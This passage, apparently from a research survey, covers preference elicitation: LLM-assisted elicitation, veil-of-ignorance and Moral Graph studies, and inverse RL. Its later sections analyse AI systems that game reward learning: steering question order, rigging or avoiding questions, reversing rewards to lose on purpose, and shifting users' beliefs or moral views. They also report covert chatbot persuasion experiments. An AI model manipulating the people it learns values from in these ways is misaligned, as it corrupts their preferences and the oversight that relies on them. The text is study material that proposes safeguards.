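*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the student's comparisons with a written description. A student might write that two courses go well together, or that afternoon laboratory sessions are a nuisance. A language model reads the description and answers about 300 comparison questions on the student's behalf.

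To measure the language model's errors, the researchers gave each simulated student known utilities and had a language model describe those utilities in words, without exact numbers. They could then check every answer against the choice the utilities implied. The model answering the questions was right about 72% of the time when it had to work through preferences, complements and substitutes step by step, and about 60% without those steps. With unlimited seats, the step-by-step version raised the value of students' schedules by 19% over the form alone, compared with 14% for 20 comparisons answered by the students themselves. About a quarter of students got a worse schedule than the form would have given them.

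The researchers also replaced the language model with a program that made random mistakes at a chosen rate. Schedules improved by 26% when the program was 70% accurate and by 4% at 60%, but became 14% worse at 55%. The language model was slightly more than 70% accurate but helped less than the program did at 70%. This may be because a model that misreads a paragraph makes the same mistake in every related question, whereas random mistakes partly cancel out. If so, an accuracy rate alone doesn't reliably show whether a language model can stand in for a person. The experiments mainly used a small model from 2024, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes.

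Huang and colleagues used a language model to question bidders in auctions of six items. They measured efficiency, the total value that bidders received as a share of the highest total possible. The standard method needed about ten interactions with each bidder to reach 75% efficiency. A language model that guessed the values of bundles it hadn't asked about needed four, and one that began with an open question needed two. Open questions were less useful for learning a bidder's exact values, and a version designed to do that took about ten more interactions than the standard method to finish.

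The 27 bidders were simulated, and the same language model played both the bidders and the questioner. It may have understood its own descriptions more easily than it would understand a real person's. A model from another company assigned broadly similar values to the same descriptions, which suggests the descriptions were at least clear.

The language model has a smaller role in *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026). A program scores several kinds of question by expected information gain, and the language model puts the highest-scoring question into words and turns people's free-text remarks into evidence about their preferences. The researchers measured regret, meaning how much worse the recommended investment portfolio was than the best one for a simulated investor with known preferences. Regret was lower than with earlier methods in the first few turns, but mixing kinds of question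 made later recommendations less stable. Utility in this system is a weighted sum of features, so it can represent a liking for a balance of shares and bonds only if someone adds "balance" as a feature.

A language model acting for someone also needs to know when to stop asking. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models 4,320 tasks, such as allocating objects or choosing an apartment for a group. A program worked out whether some action was acceptable under every preference the person might have, in which case the model should act without asking. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision 93% of the time, but 303 of its 321 errors were on tasks where it could have acted straight away, as were 468 of Claude 5 Sonnet's 551. The wording of the instructions contributed to the errors. In a second test, GPT-6 Astra got 77% of matched pairs of tasks right, and 98% when the instructions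 spelled out the required form of the answer.

### Asking with a set of options

A set-valued query shows several options and asks the person to pick one. Online shops do this whenever they list a few products. They want to include something the customer will like and to learn the customer's tastes. These aims seem to conflict, since safe options may reveal little.

Suppose a messaging app offers three privacy packages, and half its users care most about their messages while half care most about their accounts.

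| Package | Value to message-focused users | Value to account-focused users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong encryption | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Strong login security | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| Some of each | 55 | 55 | 55 |

"Some of each" is the best single recommendation. But if the app can show two packages, it should show the other two, because every user can then pick one worth 80. Any pair that includes "some of each" averages only 67.5. The best pair to recommend also works very well as a question, because the user's choice shows which type they are.

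Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) prove in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* that this holds in general. If people always pick their favourite, the best set of a given size to recommend is also a best set to ask about, when the goal is to make the best possible recommendation after one answer.

The proof starts with any set of options used as a question. For each option the person might pick, the system works out what it would recommend next, and these recommendations form a new set. Offering the new set directly is at least as good, because the person can choose among the recommendations instead of relying on the system's guess. So no question is worth more than the best set to recommend. Any set is also worth at least as much when used as a question as when recommended, because the system can always recommend whatever the person picked. The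 best set to recommend is therefore also a best question. But a best question may not be a best set to recommend. In the example, "strong encryption" and "some of each" also reveal the user's type, but they make a worse recommendation.

The proof also implies that at least one best question uses only real options, so a collector doesn't need to invent any. If choices are noisy in the way the Bradley–Terry model describes, the best set to recommend is still nearly as good a question as the best one. For a pair, noise lowers the expected value of the recommendation by at most 0.28/β, or 0.056 when β is 5 and utilities range from 0 to 1.

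Finding the best set can take a lot of computing. Ten items can form 1,023 bundles, and those bundles can form about 178 million sets of three. A greedy method starts with the best single bundle and repeatedly adds the bundle that most improves the set, which takes 3,066 evaluations for a set of three. When people choose without noise, the resulting set has at least 63% of the expected utility of the best one. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) uses this method to choose which plans to show someone who wants to overturn an automated decision.

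The equivalence holds only when the system plans one question ahead. According to *Active Collaborative Filtering* (2012), a system that plans this way can miss two questions that are valuable only together. This happened with the pairs of yes/no cases in the previous section.

### When people refuse to trade

The models in this section assume that enough of one good thing can make up for the loss of another. This assumption is usually reasonable for courses or jam, but less so for moral values. Suppose Henry would never accept a policy that lets hospitals sell patients' records, however much money it saved. Psychologists call values that people refuse to trade off in this way protected or sacred.

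Comparison questions can't distinguish a refusal from a very strong preference. If the largest saving in the survey is £10 million and Henry rejects it, his answers fit someone who would accept £11 million just as well as someone who would refuse any amount. The estimated weight then depends on the analyst's assumptions and the range of offers. Rating scales can also fail to capture a refusal. In Course Match, five courses rated 100 each still score 300 after a −200 adjustment for one unwanted pair, which beats an acceptable schedule worth 250. Some universities instead use a form that lets students name pairs of courses they refuse to take together.

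The course and auction systems also assume that an extra item never makes a bundle worse. This works for courses because a student can drop an unwanted one, but a citizen can't drop one clause from a law. For Henry, adding permission to sell records would spoil an otherwise good package. Demand queries pose another problem because they need prices, and how much someone would pay to protect their privacy depends partly on how rich they are. Using pretend money with equal budgets removes the effect of wealth, but people must still put a price on something they may think should not have one.

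The system by Tiwari and colleagues partly solves this by keeping rules separate from weights. A hard rule removes every option that breaks it, while a soft rule only lowers an option's score. A collector could ask Henry what would make him reject a package regardless of its other contents, and then estimate his trade-offs among the remaining packages. The form should let him answer "I would not trade these".

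Hard rules may rule out every option. If every available policy exposes some records, Henry may still much prefer one that exposes ten to one that exposes ten thousand, so it is worth including a few questions in which both options break the rule. In the tests by Li and colleagues, when no option met all the requirements, the model had to propose the smallest change from a list of permitted ones. For moral rules, the person would have to say which changes are permitted.

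Sometimes the system can choose a package for Henry without asking him for an exchange rate between privacy and savings. It can do this when the same package is best for him whether privacy counts a little more than savings or infinitely more. This extends the rule that Li and colleagues used for deciding when to act, although they tested it on missing information about preferences, not on people who refuse to trade.

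## Staging reflection, conversation and tasks in sequence

Henry's refusal to let hospitals sell records might soften or harden if he thought about the patients that the money could treat. Such a change would be a nuisance in most of the surveys described so far, which are designed to measure stable views. In a staged sequence, the designer puts a step between two answers, such as an argument or a conversation, to see how it affects the second. Designers can also stage tasks, so that a person's actions in one task help explain their actions in another.

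### Before-and-after designs

In the basic layout, participants answer a question, complete a step (reflection, conversation or a task), then answer again immediately and once more some weeks later. A randomly selected control group answers at the same times but skips the step.

Suppose 400 people say whether a patient with dependants should get priority for a kidney. Half of them then read arguments on both sides, and everyone answers again.

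| Group | Switched from yes to no | Switched from no to yes | Yes at first | Yes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the arguments | 44 of 100 | 14 of 100 | 50% | 35% |
| Only answered twice | 20 of 100 | 16 of 100 | 50% | 48% |

In the control group, 36 people changed their answers through noise or drift, so the arguments probably added only about 22 of the 58 changes in the first group. Without the control group, a researcher might attribute all 58 to the arguments. The arguments made people much more likely to abandon a yes but no more likely to abandon a no. The researcher still can't tell which of the 44 people would have switched anyway.

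The follow-up shows whether the arguments had a lasting effect. If 35% of the first group still say yes a month later and the control group is still at 48%, they did. If both groups are at 48%, the effect has worn off.

People may also stick to their first answer to seem consistent, which would hide some of the effect. To measure this, the designer can have a third group read the arguments without answering first. Giving the control group something unrelated to read would show whether the arguments or just the pause changed people's answers.

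### Moral choices behind a veil of ignorance

In 1971 the philosopher John Rawls proposed choosing the principles of a just society as if from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place you would have in it. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, tested whether a similar exercise changes people's later moral judgments. They ran seven experiments with 6,261 people in total and registered their plans for four of the experiments in advance.

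In the footbridge version, participants first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six people affected. They would have a five in six chance of living if the man was pushed and a one in six chance if he was not. Thinking only of their own interests, they said what they would want the decision-maker to do. They then judged the ordinary footbridge case, which was the only case the control group judged. People who had done the exercise were more likely than the control group to approve of pushing.

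The exercise also made people more likely to choose the greater total benefit in a medical dilemma, a question about self-driving cars and a real donation. Marketplace's *want to be fair try ignorance* (2020) describes the donation, in which $200 could cure two people of blindness in India or one in the United States. The veil group imagined having a two in three chance of being one of the Indian patients and a one in three chance of being the American. They were more likely to give the money to the Indian charity.

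The exercise involves probabilities and imagining other people's positions, and either could affect judgments without any impartial thinking. An experiment with 735 people tested for this with a dilemma in which a self-driving car could either hit nine pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. The veil group imagined a nine in ten chance of being a pedestrian, while the control group imagined a nine in ten chance of being the passenger. Both groups reasoned similarly, but only the veil group gave each of the ten people equal weight. The veil group was more likely to approve of swerving.

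The weakness of this comparison is that people who just repeated their previous answer would have produced the same result, because self-interest favoured the pedestrians in one group and the passenger in the other. However, Huang and colleagues report that anchoring, the pull of an earlier response, doesn't explain the effects they found.

In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues used the same sequence for a COVID-19 dilemma about a hospital's last ventilator. A 65-year-old had arrived moments before a 25-year-old, and whichever patient got the ventilator would live to 80. In a study of 414 people and a repeat with 1,276, imagining an even chance of being either patient made people more likely to favour saving the younger one. Older participants tended to support this if they had done the exercise and oppose it if they hadn't.

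The procedure has two limits as a before-and-after design. Participants don't give a moral judgment before the exercise, so the results show a difference between groups but not which individuals changed their minds. They also give their judgment straight after the exercise, so it's unclear how long the effect lasts. *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno et al., 2023) found, in a study of self-driving cars, that the effect seemed to depend on the order in which people received information.

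### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) also tested whether people stood by their choices. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and analysed data from the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four players who harvested trees from fields of unequal quality. The other three players were bots, although most participants believed they were human.

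Each participant chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help with the harvest. The assistant could help the players with the poorest fields, or it could collect as many trees as possible by helping the players with the richest fields. The veil group chose before learning which field they had, and the control group chose afterwards.

After the round, the researchers randomly assigned each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another, hypothetical round. Some people now stood to lose from the principle that had just helped them. The last column below compares how often these people repeated their choice.

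| Study | People recruited | What was different | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off | Odds ratio for repeating a choice that now hurt them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version, with the harvest described | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 891 | Participants played the game live | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 | No significant difference |
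| 5 | 235 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant difference | No significant difference |

An odds ratio above 1 means the veil group was more likely to make the choice. For example, if 50% of the control group chose to help the worst-off, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean 72% of the veil group did. The figure of 9.3 from the small first study is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6.

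In study 2, people in the veil group were more likely to repeat a choice to help the worst-off than a choice of the largest harvest. Among people who had chosen to help the worst-off while they had a poor field and then moved to a rich one, 66% of the veil group repeated their choice, compared with 30% of the control group. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest and then moved to a poor field, only 29% of the veil group and 33% of the control group did so.

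This result doesn't prove that the veil made anyone more committed to fairness. Suppose that 40 out of 100 people with poor fields always help the worst-off, and the other 60 always look after themselves. If they know their field, all 100 choose to help the worst-off, and 40% repeat the choice after moving to a rich field. Behind the veil, the 60 self-interested people don't know which principle will benefit them. If half of them choose to help the worst-off, 70 people make that choice, and the 40 who repeat it are 57% of them. The veil group looks more committed although nobody's values have changed. Part of the observed difference could have arisen this way.

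The test also came soon after the choice (study 2 took 11 minutes on average), and no money depended on the second answer. The test shows that people would repeat a choice against their interests within one sitting, but not that they would still endorse it weeks later.

Weidinger and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to people thinking about fairness. In study 1, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in what they chose behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for their attitudes to risk. But people gave these explanations after choosing, and someone who has just chosen to help the worst-off may naturally describe that choice as fair.

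The two lines of research are compatible, even though one exercise led people towards the greatest total benefit and the other towards helping the worst-off. In the footbridge case somebody dies whatever happens, so concern for the worst-off doesn't settle the question, and saving five people is the obvious impartial choice. In the harvesting game people had to choose between total benefit and helping the worst-off, and most people behind the veil chose to help the worst-off. A designer who uses only one kind of dilemma could easily draw too broad a conclusion about what impartial people want.

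### Moral Graph Elicitation

The step between answers can also be a conversation. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) present Moral Graph Elicitation in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* In this method, a chatbot interviews people about their values, and people then judge which values are wiser. They tried it with 500 people who represented the US population by age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three difficult requests to ChatGPT, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. Half finished within 15 minutes.

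1. **Interview.** A chatbot based on GPT-4 asks what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If the person gives a slogan or a rule, the chatbot may ask what good the rule protects, when the person has lived by it, or what someone they admire would pay attention to.
2. **Values card.** The chatbot summarises the answers on a card, which has a title and a list of things to pay attention to when choosing. A card called "Igniting Curiosity", for example, includes signs of genuine curiosity and opportunities to guide users towards their passions. If an earlier participant's card seems to express the same value, the person sees that card and says how well it fits.
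3. **Story.** GPT-4 takes two cards that may serve the same deeper aim and writes a story about someone who moves from one to the other. In one story, a person who wanted to instil discipline realises that the real aim was a sense of achievement, and that curiosity is a better way to get there.
4. **Judgment.** Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser. They can answer yes, no or not sure.
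5. **Graph.** If most people say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one for that context. They rank the values with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by their links, so a value scores more highly if the values it improves on also score highly.

The result was a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value was placed fairly. The ranking may also have reflected relevant experience. "Informed Autonomy", the most common value among people who said they had had or considered an abortion, rose in the ranking as the researchers added more judgments, but fell slightly in a simple vote count. This is only one value, so it is weak evidence that the method finds expertise in general.

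The main objection is that participants may have been responding to good storytelling, since Klingefjord and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They also point out that the arrows form only one small loop, which suggests that people's judgments are consistent with one another. But there would also be few loops if GPT-4 mostly wrote stories in whichever direction it found more plausible.

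A designer could test the objection by showing a random half of participants the reverse story, in which someone moves from curiosity to discipline. If 70% of people see a gain in wisdom in the original story and 25% see one in the reverse, their judgments probably reflect the values. If the figures are 70% and 65%, GPT-4 could have produced an arrow in either direction by choosing which story to write.

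The method also doesn't show that participants became wiser themselves. They judged a fictional person's change of values, and no control group answered the same questions without the stories.

### How accurate the AI interviews were

A chatbot can interview hundreds of people at once and, unlike a fixed questionnaire, ask each of them follow-up questions. But it may misreport what they say. In the trial, 97% of participants finished a card. When the researchers merged similar cards, 95% of participants felt that the merged version represented them well. People whose first message sounded like a political slogan felt as well represented as everyone else.

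These figures measure satisfaction, and people can be satisfied with a summary that leaves out something important. In a transcript the researchers published, a participant wanted ChatGPT to encourage only Christians to follow their religion, saying that encouraging Muslims or Buddhists to follow theirs would violate the participant's own faith. The chatbot replied that the card was personal and wouldn't guide conversations with all users, although the project was collecting values for a shared system. The participant then accepted the card, "but only with fellow Christians".

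The card omits this restriction and says that ChatGPT should help users follow "their religious beliefs". Anyone who read only the card would think the participant held the opposite view of other religions. Designers should keep the transcript linked to the card.

Researchers could check accuracy more strictly by having a second chatbot interview the same people a week later and comparing the two cards. They could also use each person's card to predict that person's choices in situations held back for testing, as earlier studies did with written value profiles. Randomly assigning some people to a human interviewer would show whether the chatbot steers people towards certain kinds of value.

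### Learning goals from a series of tasks

People also show what they value through their actions. Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer someone's goals from their behaviour by finding rewards that would make that behaviour sensible. One task is rarely enough to identify those goals. For example, someone who takes the train when it is both the cheapest and the greenest option could care about money, the environment or both. The designer learns more by watching the same person choose when flying is cheaper.

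Suppose Isabel plays two maze games. In the first, she walks past square Y to square X, three steps further on, and stays there. She may care only about X, or she may also value Y. The designer then moves the walls so that X is 11 steps away and Y is 4 steps away in another direction. This time Isabel goes to Y and stays there, so she must value Y.

The two mazes also show roughly how much. If each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 20%, Isabel's choices imply that

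$$0.8^{7} \le \frac{\text{value of Y}}{\text{value of X}} \le 0.8^{3}$$

Y is therefore worth between 21% and 51% as much to her as X. The upper limit comes from the first maze, where she left Y for a square three steps away, and the lower limit from the second, where X was seven steps further away than Y. This reasoning works only if the same person plays both mazes, since two players might have different goals.

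The example adapts a maze from Amin and Singh (2016), *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish two reasons why behaviour may fail to reveal a person's rewards. First, as with utilities, no experiment can determine the zero point or the unit of the rewards, but this doesn't matter for predicting behaviour. Second, a particular task may not separate two goals, which a designer can solve by adding more tasks.

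Amin and Singh prove that a designer who can build any task needs surprisingly few tasks to learn what a person values. The designer first pairs up the places a person could be and lets the person stay or move to the other place in the pair. Each task halves the number of candidates for the best place, and the same procedure finds the worst. At every other place, the designer then offers a choice between staying and a gamble that leads to the best or the worst place. Adjusting the odds over several tasks shows how much the person values each place on a scale from worst to best.

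The number of tasks grows only with the logarithm of the number of places divided by the permitted error. For 100 places and an error of 1% of the scale, about 20 tasks are enough. But the designer must know what the person would do from each of the 100 places in every task, or about 2,000 choices in total. The proof also assumes that the person never makes a mistake.

Designers can rarely build whatever task they like, so Amin and Singh also consider a fixed list of possible tasks. They show that a designer who always chooses the task guaranteed to rule out the most remaining possibilities needs only somewhat more tasks than the best plan. Their simulations used mazes of 100 squares, with one worth 10 points and five worth 1 point each. Even the best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 points on at least one square. A follow-up, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017),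 uses several tasks to learn rewards that also apply to new tasks.

In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) instead choose the next task by looking for the one where acting on the current estimate would probably lose the most reward. This avoids collecting demonstrations about details that would never affect behaviour.

The method was tested on mazes with three goals and some dangerous squares. It located all three goals after two demonstrations in each of three specially designed mazes. Repeating one maze revealed only the nearest goal. Random mazes also failed to reveal all three, and some had no route to any goal.

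Designed tasks didn't always beat random ones. The researchers trained new agents on the learned rewards and tested them in unfamiliar settings, scoring them on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert performance. In a more realistic maze, agents scored 71 with designed tasks, 53 with random tasks and 52 with a single task. For a simulated running robot, random tasks did about as well as designed ones.

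The researchers knew the right answers in these tests because they had set the goals. Nobody has such an answer to check against for a person's own values, and a mistake can look like a preference. If Isabel takes a wrong turn and gives up, the method may identify the place where she stopped as her goal. Asking her why she stopped would help distinguish a mistake from a preference.

### How much weight a reflective answer deserves

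A person may give one answer at first and another after reflection. Weidinger and colleagues regard stable preferences that people endorse on reflection as more authoritative than unreflective ones. They add that developers relying on such preferences would need to update an AI system less often. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that people's values improve as they meet new situations and notice things they had missed, and that averaging everyone's current values would throw away this learning.

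The opposing argument is that "reflection" covers many different procedures, which may lead to different answers. In the veil exercise for the footbridge case, a person says what they would want out of self-interest if they could be anyone involved. Someone who believes it is wrong to use a man's death as a means will object that the exercise leaves out what makes pushing him wrong. Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that the veil results support consequentialist ethics, which judges acts by their outcomes. The results can support that conclusion only if the exercise is a good guide to what is right, which the objector denies.

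Stability doesn't settle the disagreement either, because people may repeat an answer just to look consistent, and a later answer may reflect tiredness instead of thought.

The case for using the later answer is strongest when the step corrects a mistake the person would recognise, such as a false belief or a misunderstood question. It is weaker when the step asks them to adopt a moral viewpoint they might reject. A designer could show people both answers and ask which one an AI system should act on, and why. Ideally, people would also say before the step whether they consider it a fair way to think about the question, because afterwards they may defend it to justify their new answer.

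Comparing two reasonable procedures also helps. Suppose 50% of people approve of a policy at first. If 35% approve after a veil exercise and 36% of a separate group approve after discussing arguments on both sides, that agreement is a reason to give the later answers more weight. If 60% approve after the discussion instead, the result depends largely on which procedure the designer chooses, and the designer should report the original answers alongside both sets of later ones.

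## When the questioner changes the answers

A designer who chooses how a person reflects may also be choosing the person's answer. An AI system that picks its own questions makes this choice with every question, and its training can favour some answers over others. The danger is greatest when the same system learns what a person values and earns reward for satisfying those values. Some values are easier to satisfy, so the system can earn more reward by asking in ways that produce them.

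### The incentive to steer

Suppose a shopping assistant needs to know whether Julia is happy with the cheapest brand. If she says yes, she will be easy to please and the assistant will earn 10 points. If she says no, it will earn 5. When the assistant first asks about budgets, 70% of people like Julia say yes. When it first asks about quality, 40% do. Its expected earnings are

$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 5 = 8.5 \quad \text{(budget first)} \qquad 0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 5 = 7 \quad \text{(quality first)}$$

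Training for high scores will therefore lead the assistant to ask about budgets first, whether or not anyone intends it, although that order teaches it nothing more about what Julia values. Asking in that order gains 1.5 points, which is the increase in the chance of a yes (0.3) multiplied by the extra reward for a yes (5). The incentive would vanish if both answers earned the same reward or if the order didn't affect her answer, but designers can't count on the second condition, given the order effects in the trolley experiments.

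Adaptive surveys that choose questions by expected information gain don't have this problem, because that score doesn't depend on which answer is convenient. The problem appears when one score measures both how much a system learns about people and how well it serves them, as can happen when a system keeps learning from its users while it works for them.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two ways such learning can go wrong. In its model, a system takes actions, such as asking questions, and receives observations, such as answers. The full record of both is a history, $h$. A learning process, $\rho$, gives the probability of each reward function $R$ after each history. A policy, $\pi$, is the system's rule for choosing actions, and $\xi$ represents the system's initial beliefs about the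 environment.

A learning process is unriggable if the reward function that the system expects to learn is the same under every policy:

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\,R \quad \text{does not depend on } \pi$$

This must also hold from any point partway through. The shopping assistant's process is riggable because the expected mix is 70% "yes" and 30% "no" with one order, but 40% "yes" and 60% "no" with the other.

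A process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone settles the reward function and the system only discovers which environment, $\mu$, it is in. Formally, there must be a fixed rule $\eta$, linking environments to reward functions, such that

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer. Banking earns the child 10 points and medicine earns 1.

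| What the child believes | Type of process | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | Uninfluenceable | Asking either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | The chance of "banker" is 50% either way, but when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent decides the career |
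| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Riggable | The child picks a career by picking a parent |

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the converse is false, as the second row shows. However, Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process has the same expected results as some uninfluenceable one if the set of possible environments is large enough.

Unriggability constrains only averages, so a system can still manipulate an unriggable process. In another of their examples, a coin toss determines whether a system will play white or black at chess, and the system is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded for losing. The chance of a reward for a white win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable, but the system will reverse the reward because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

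A survey could fail in the same way if a question were so confusing that everyone who meant yes said no and vice versa. If opinion were evenly split, the overall percentages would be right even though every individual answer was wrong. Asking the same people again in plainer words would reveal the problem, but only if the collector had kept each person's answers linked.

Riggable processes can be worse. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, whichever career follows. A child who knows both answers in advance will still ask her, for a total of 9 points, because asking the father leads to medicine, which is worth only 1 point. The child gives up a point for no benefit under either career.

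In simulations, Armstrong and colleagues also found that a system may avoid asking. When both parents would have said doctor, the system asked neither, so it still treated the two careers as equally likely. It then collected the banker's prize and counted this as 4.9 points, although its score by the correct standard, the doctor's, was −0.1. A system that learns values could similarly skip questions whose answers would make its job harder.

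### The counterfactual repair

One proposed fix is to base the reward on something the system can't affect. A system that must maximise whatever reward someone writes on a note an hour from now can forge the note. Forgery achieves nothing if the system must instead maximise the reward that someone would have written had nobody switched the system on. The same method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer picks a default policy, and the system maximises the reward function it would have learned by following that policy.

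The shopping assistant's designer could declare that the answer that counts is the one Julia would give if asked about quality first. The assistant could still ask about budgets first, but her reply would only be evidence about the answer that counts, and it might be weak evidence. Given only the 70% and 40% figures, the chance that someone who says yes after the budget question would also say yes after the quality question could be anywhere from 14% to 57%. Julia can't be asked both ways for the first time, so nobody can narrow the range by doing that, and the practical course is to ask about quality first.

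In the simulations, the default policy was to ask the mother, which made her answer correct by definition, so the repair doesn't show that the official order is the right one. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. The designer therefore has to decide a great deal in advance, and may have to give up the chance to correct mistakes later.

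### One-step hypotheticals

Stuart Armstrong, the first author of that paper, has also proposed limiting the questioner's influence by asking very little. *One-step hypothetical preferences* describes brief interventions, such as a friend's question or an email, that prompt a person to make a judgment they weren't already making. Each must be the first intervention in some short period, perhaps a week, so that the reaction stays close to the person's initial view.

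The question can still be new to the person, for example whether Neanderthals should have human rights if explorers found a living tribe. Nobody could ask one person every such question, so an AI system would have to estimate most of the reactions. Armstrong expects these reactions to contradict one another when the wording or timing changes, and treats the pattern of contradictions as information.

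*A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (Armstrong, 2019) describes asking someone to price a small violin. The person's valuations average about 5.5, but they vary with the time of day and with whether the seller calls the violin "handmade". A system that knew all these reactions could consider which of them best represented the person. In practice, it could question the person only once or twice before the questions changed their attitude to the violin. To do better, it would have to learn from how the same person valued other things.

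A reader commenting on the post asks whether the later answers are really the tainted ones, since people's opinions usually improve as they think longer. The proposal gives up that improvement to avoid manipulation. It would exclude the interviews in which people revised their views on kidney allocation, and exercises such as the veil of ignorance.

It would also make linked answers slow to collect. At one question a week, the 24 choices in the kidney survey would take almost six months, and people's views might drift in that time. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* criticises the wider scheme for relying on "amnesiac single-shot modules" instead of an explicit model of the person that could make the answers consistent.

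A designer can keep part of the benefit by starting each session with a randomly chosen situation, then running the longer sequence and comparing the opening answers with the later ones.

### Whose preferences count when preferences change

Even a perfectly neutral first interview wouldn't settle what to do if the person's preferences changed later, perhaps because of the AI system. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person who can be in several cognitive states, each with its own reward function. The system's actions can move the person between states.

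In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, but if he sees them, he will come to believe them and want more. The first showing scores −100 by Bob's original preferences, and each later showing scores +100 by his new ones.

One natural rule is to judge each moment by the person's preferences at that moment. Under this rule, the system loses 100 points at the first step and gains 100 at every later step, so converting Bob yields a net gain from the third step on. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained on clicks follow roughly this rule.

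Counting only the earliest preferences protects Bob if he starts out uninterested. But if he is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him a believer even if he later starts to doubt. The rule can also make people miserable. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

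Judging everything by a person's latest preferences takes account of what they have learned. But it also lets the system do anything to Bob, as long as he ends up approving. Carroll and colleagues see ordinary RLHF as close to this rule, because people judge a chatbot's reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

They also examine five less obvious rules:

| Rule | Main weakness |
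|---|---|
| Use the preferences the person would have had without the system | It gives up on improving those preferences, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Follow present preferences, but forbid any effect on how they develop | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Consider only the next moment | Some influence, such as clickbait, works immediately |
| Treat one set of preferences as correct | Someone must choose it, and pursuing it may move the person away from it |
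| Act only if every set of preferences the person could have rates the result at least as highly as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

Several of these rules require knowing how the person would have developed if the system had done nothing, which is hard to define for a system that someone uses every day.

Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same scores can describe influence that seems good and influence that seems bad. If the system gave piano lessons to a child who hated them at first and later loved them, the scores could match Bob's, but many people would approve. A formula that contains only the scores would give the same result in both cases.

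A collector should therefore keep earlier answers when new ones arrive, date each answer, and record what the system did in between. Overwriting the old answers would mean using the "latest preferences" rule without anyone having chosen it.

### How far conversations shift stated views

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that a short conversation with an AI system can change what people say they think. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed a political issue with a model instructed to persuade them. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A conversation was 41% more persuasive than a single written message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's initial effect remained.

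Other effects faded more. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI shifted attitudes by 12.9 percentage points right after the conversation but only 1.9 points at follow-up. Human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. In a separate study of charitable giving, neither AI nor professional canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

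How much a chatbot changes people's views also depends on the setting. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers had a chatbot slip arguments about universal basic income into people's ordinary conversations, with modest results. A single open conversation inside a survey shifted the views of 1,406 people by an average of 0.36 standard deviations. The modest results are fairly reassuring about everyday use, but a value interview is more like the survey conversation, because the person concentrates on one topic and reports a view straight afterwards.

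A chatbot can also shift people's moral judgments. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts such as promoting an incompetent relative. The participants discussed four acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their ratings and four with one that avoided moral topics. On a nine-point scale, the first chatbot lowered harsh ratings from 7.5 to 7.0 and raised mild ones from 3.2 to 4.4. Both shifts lasted at least two weeks, and ratings didn't change after the neutral chats.

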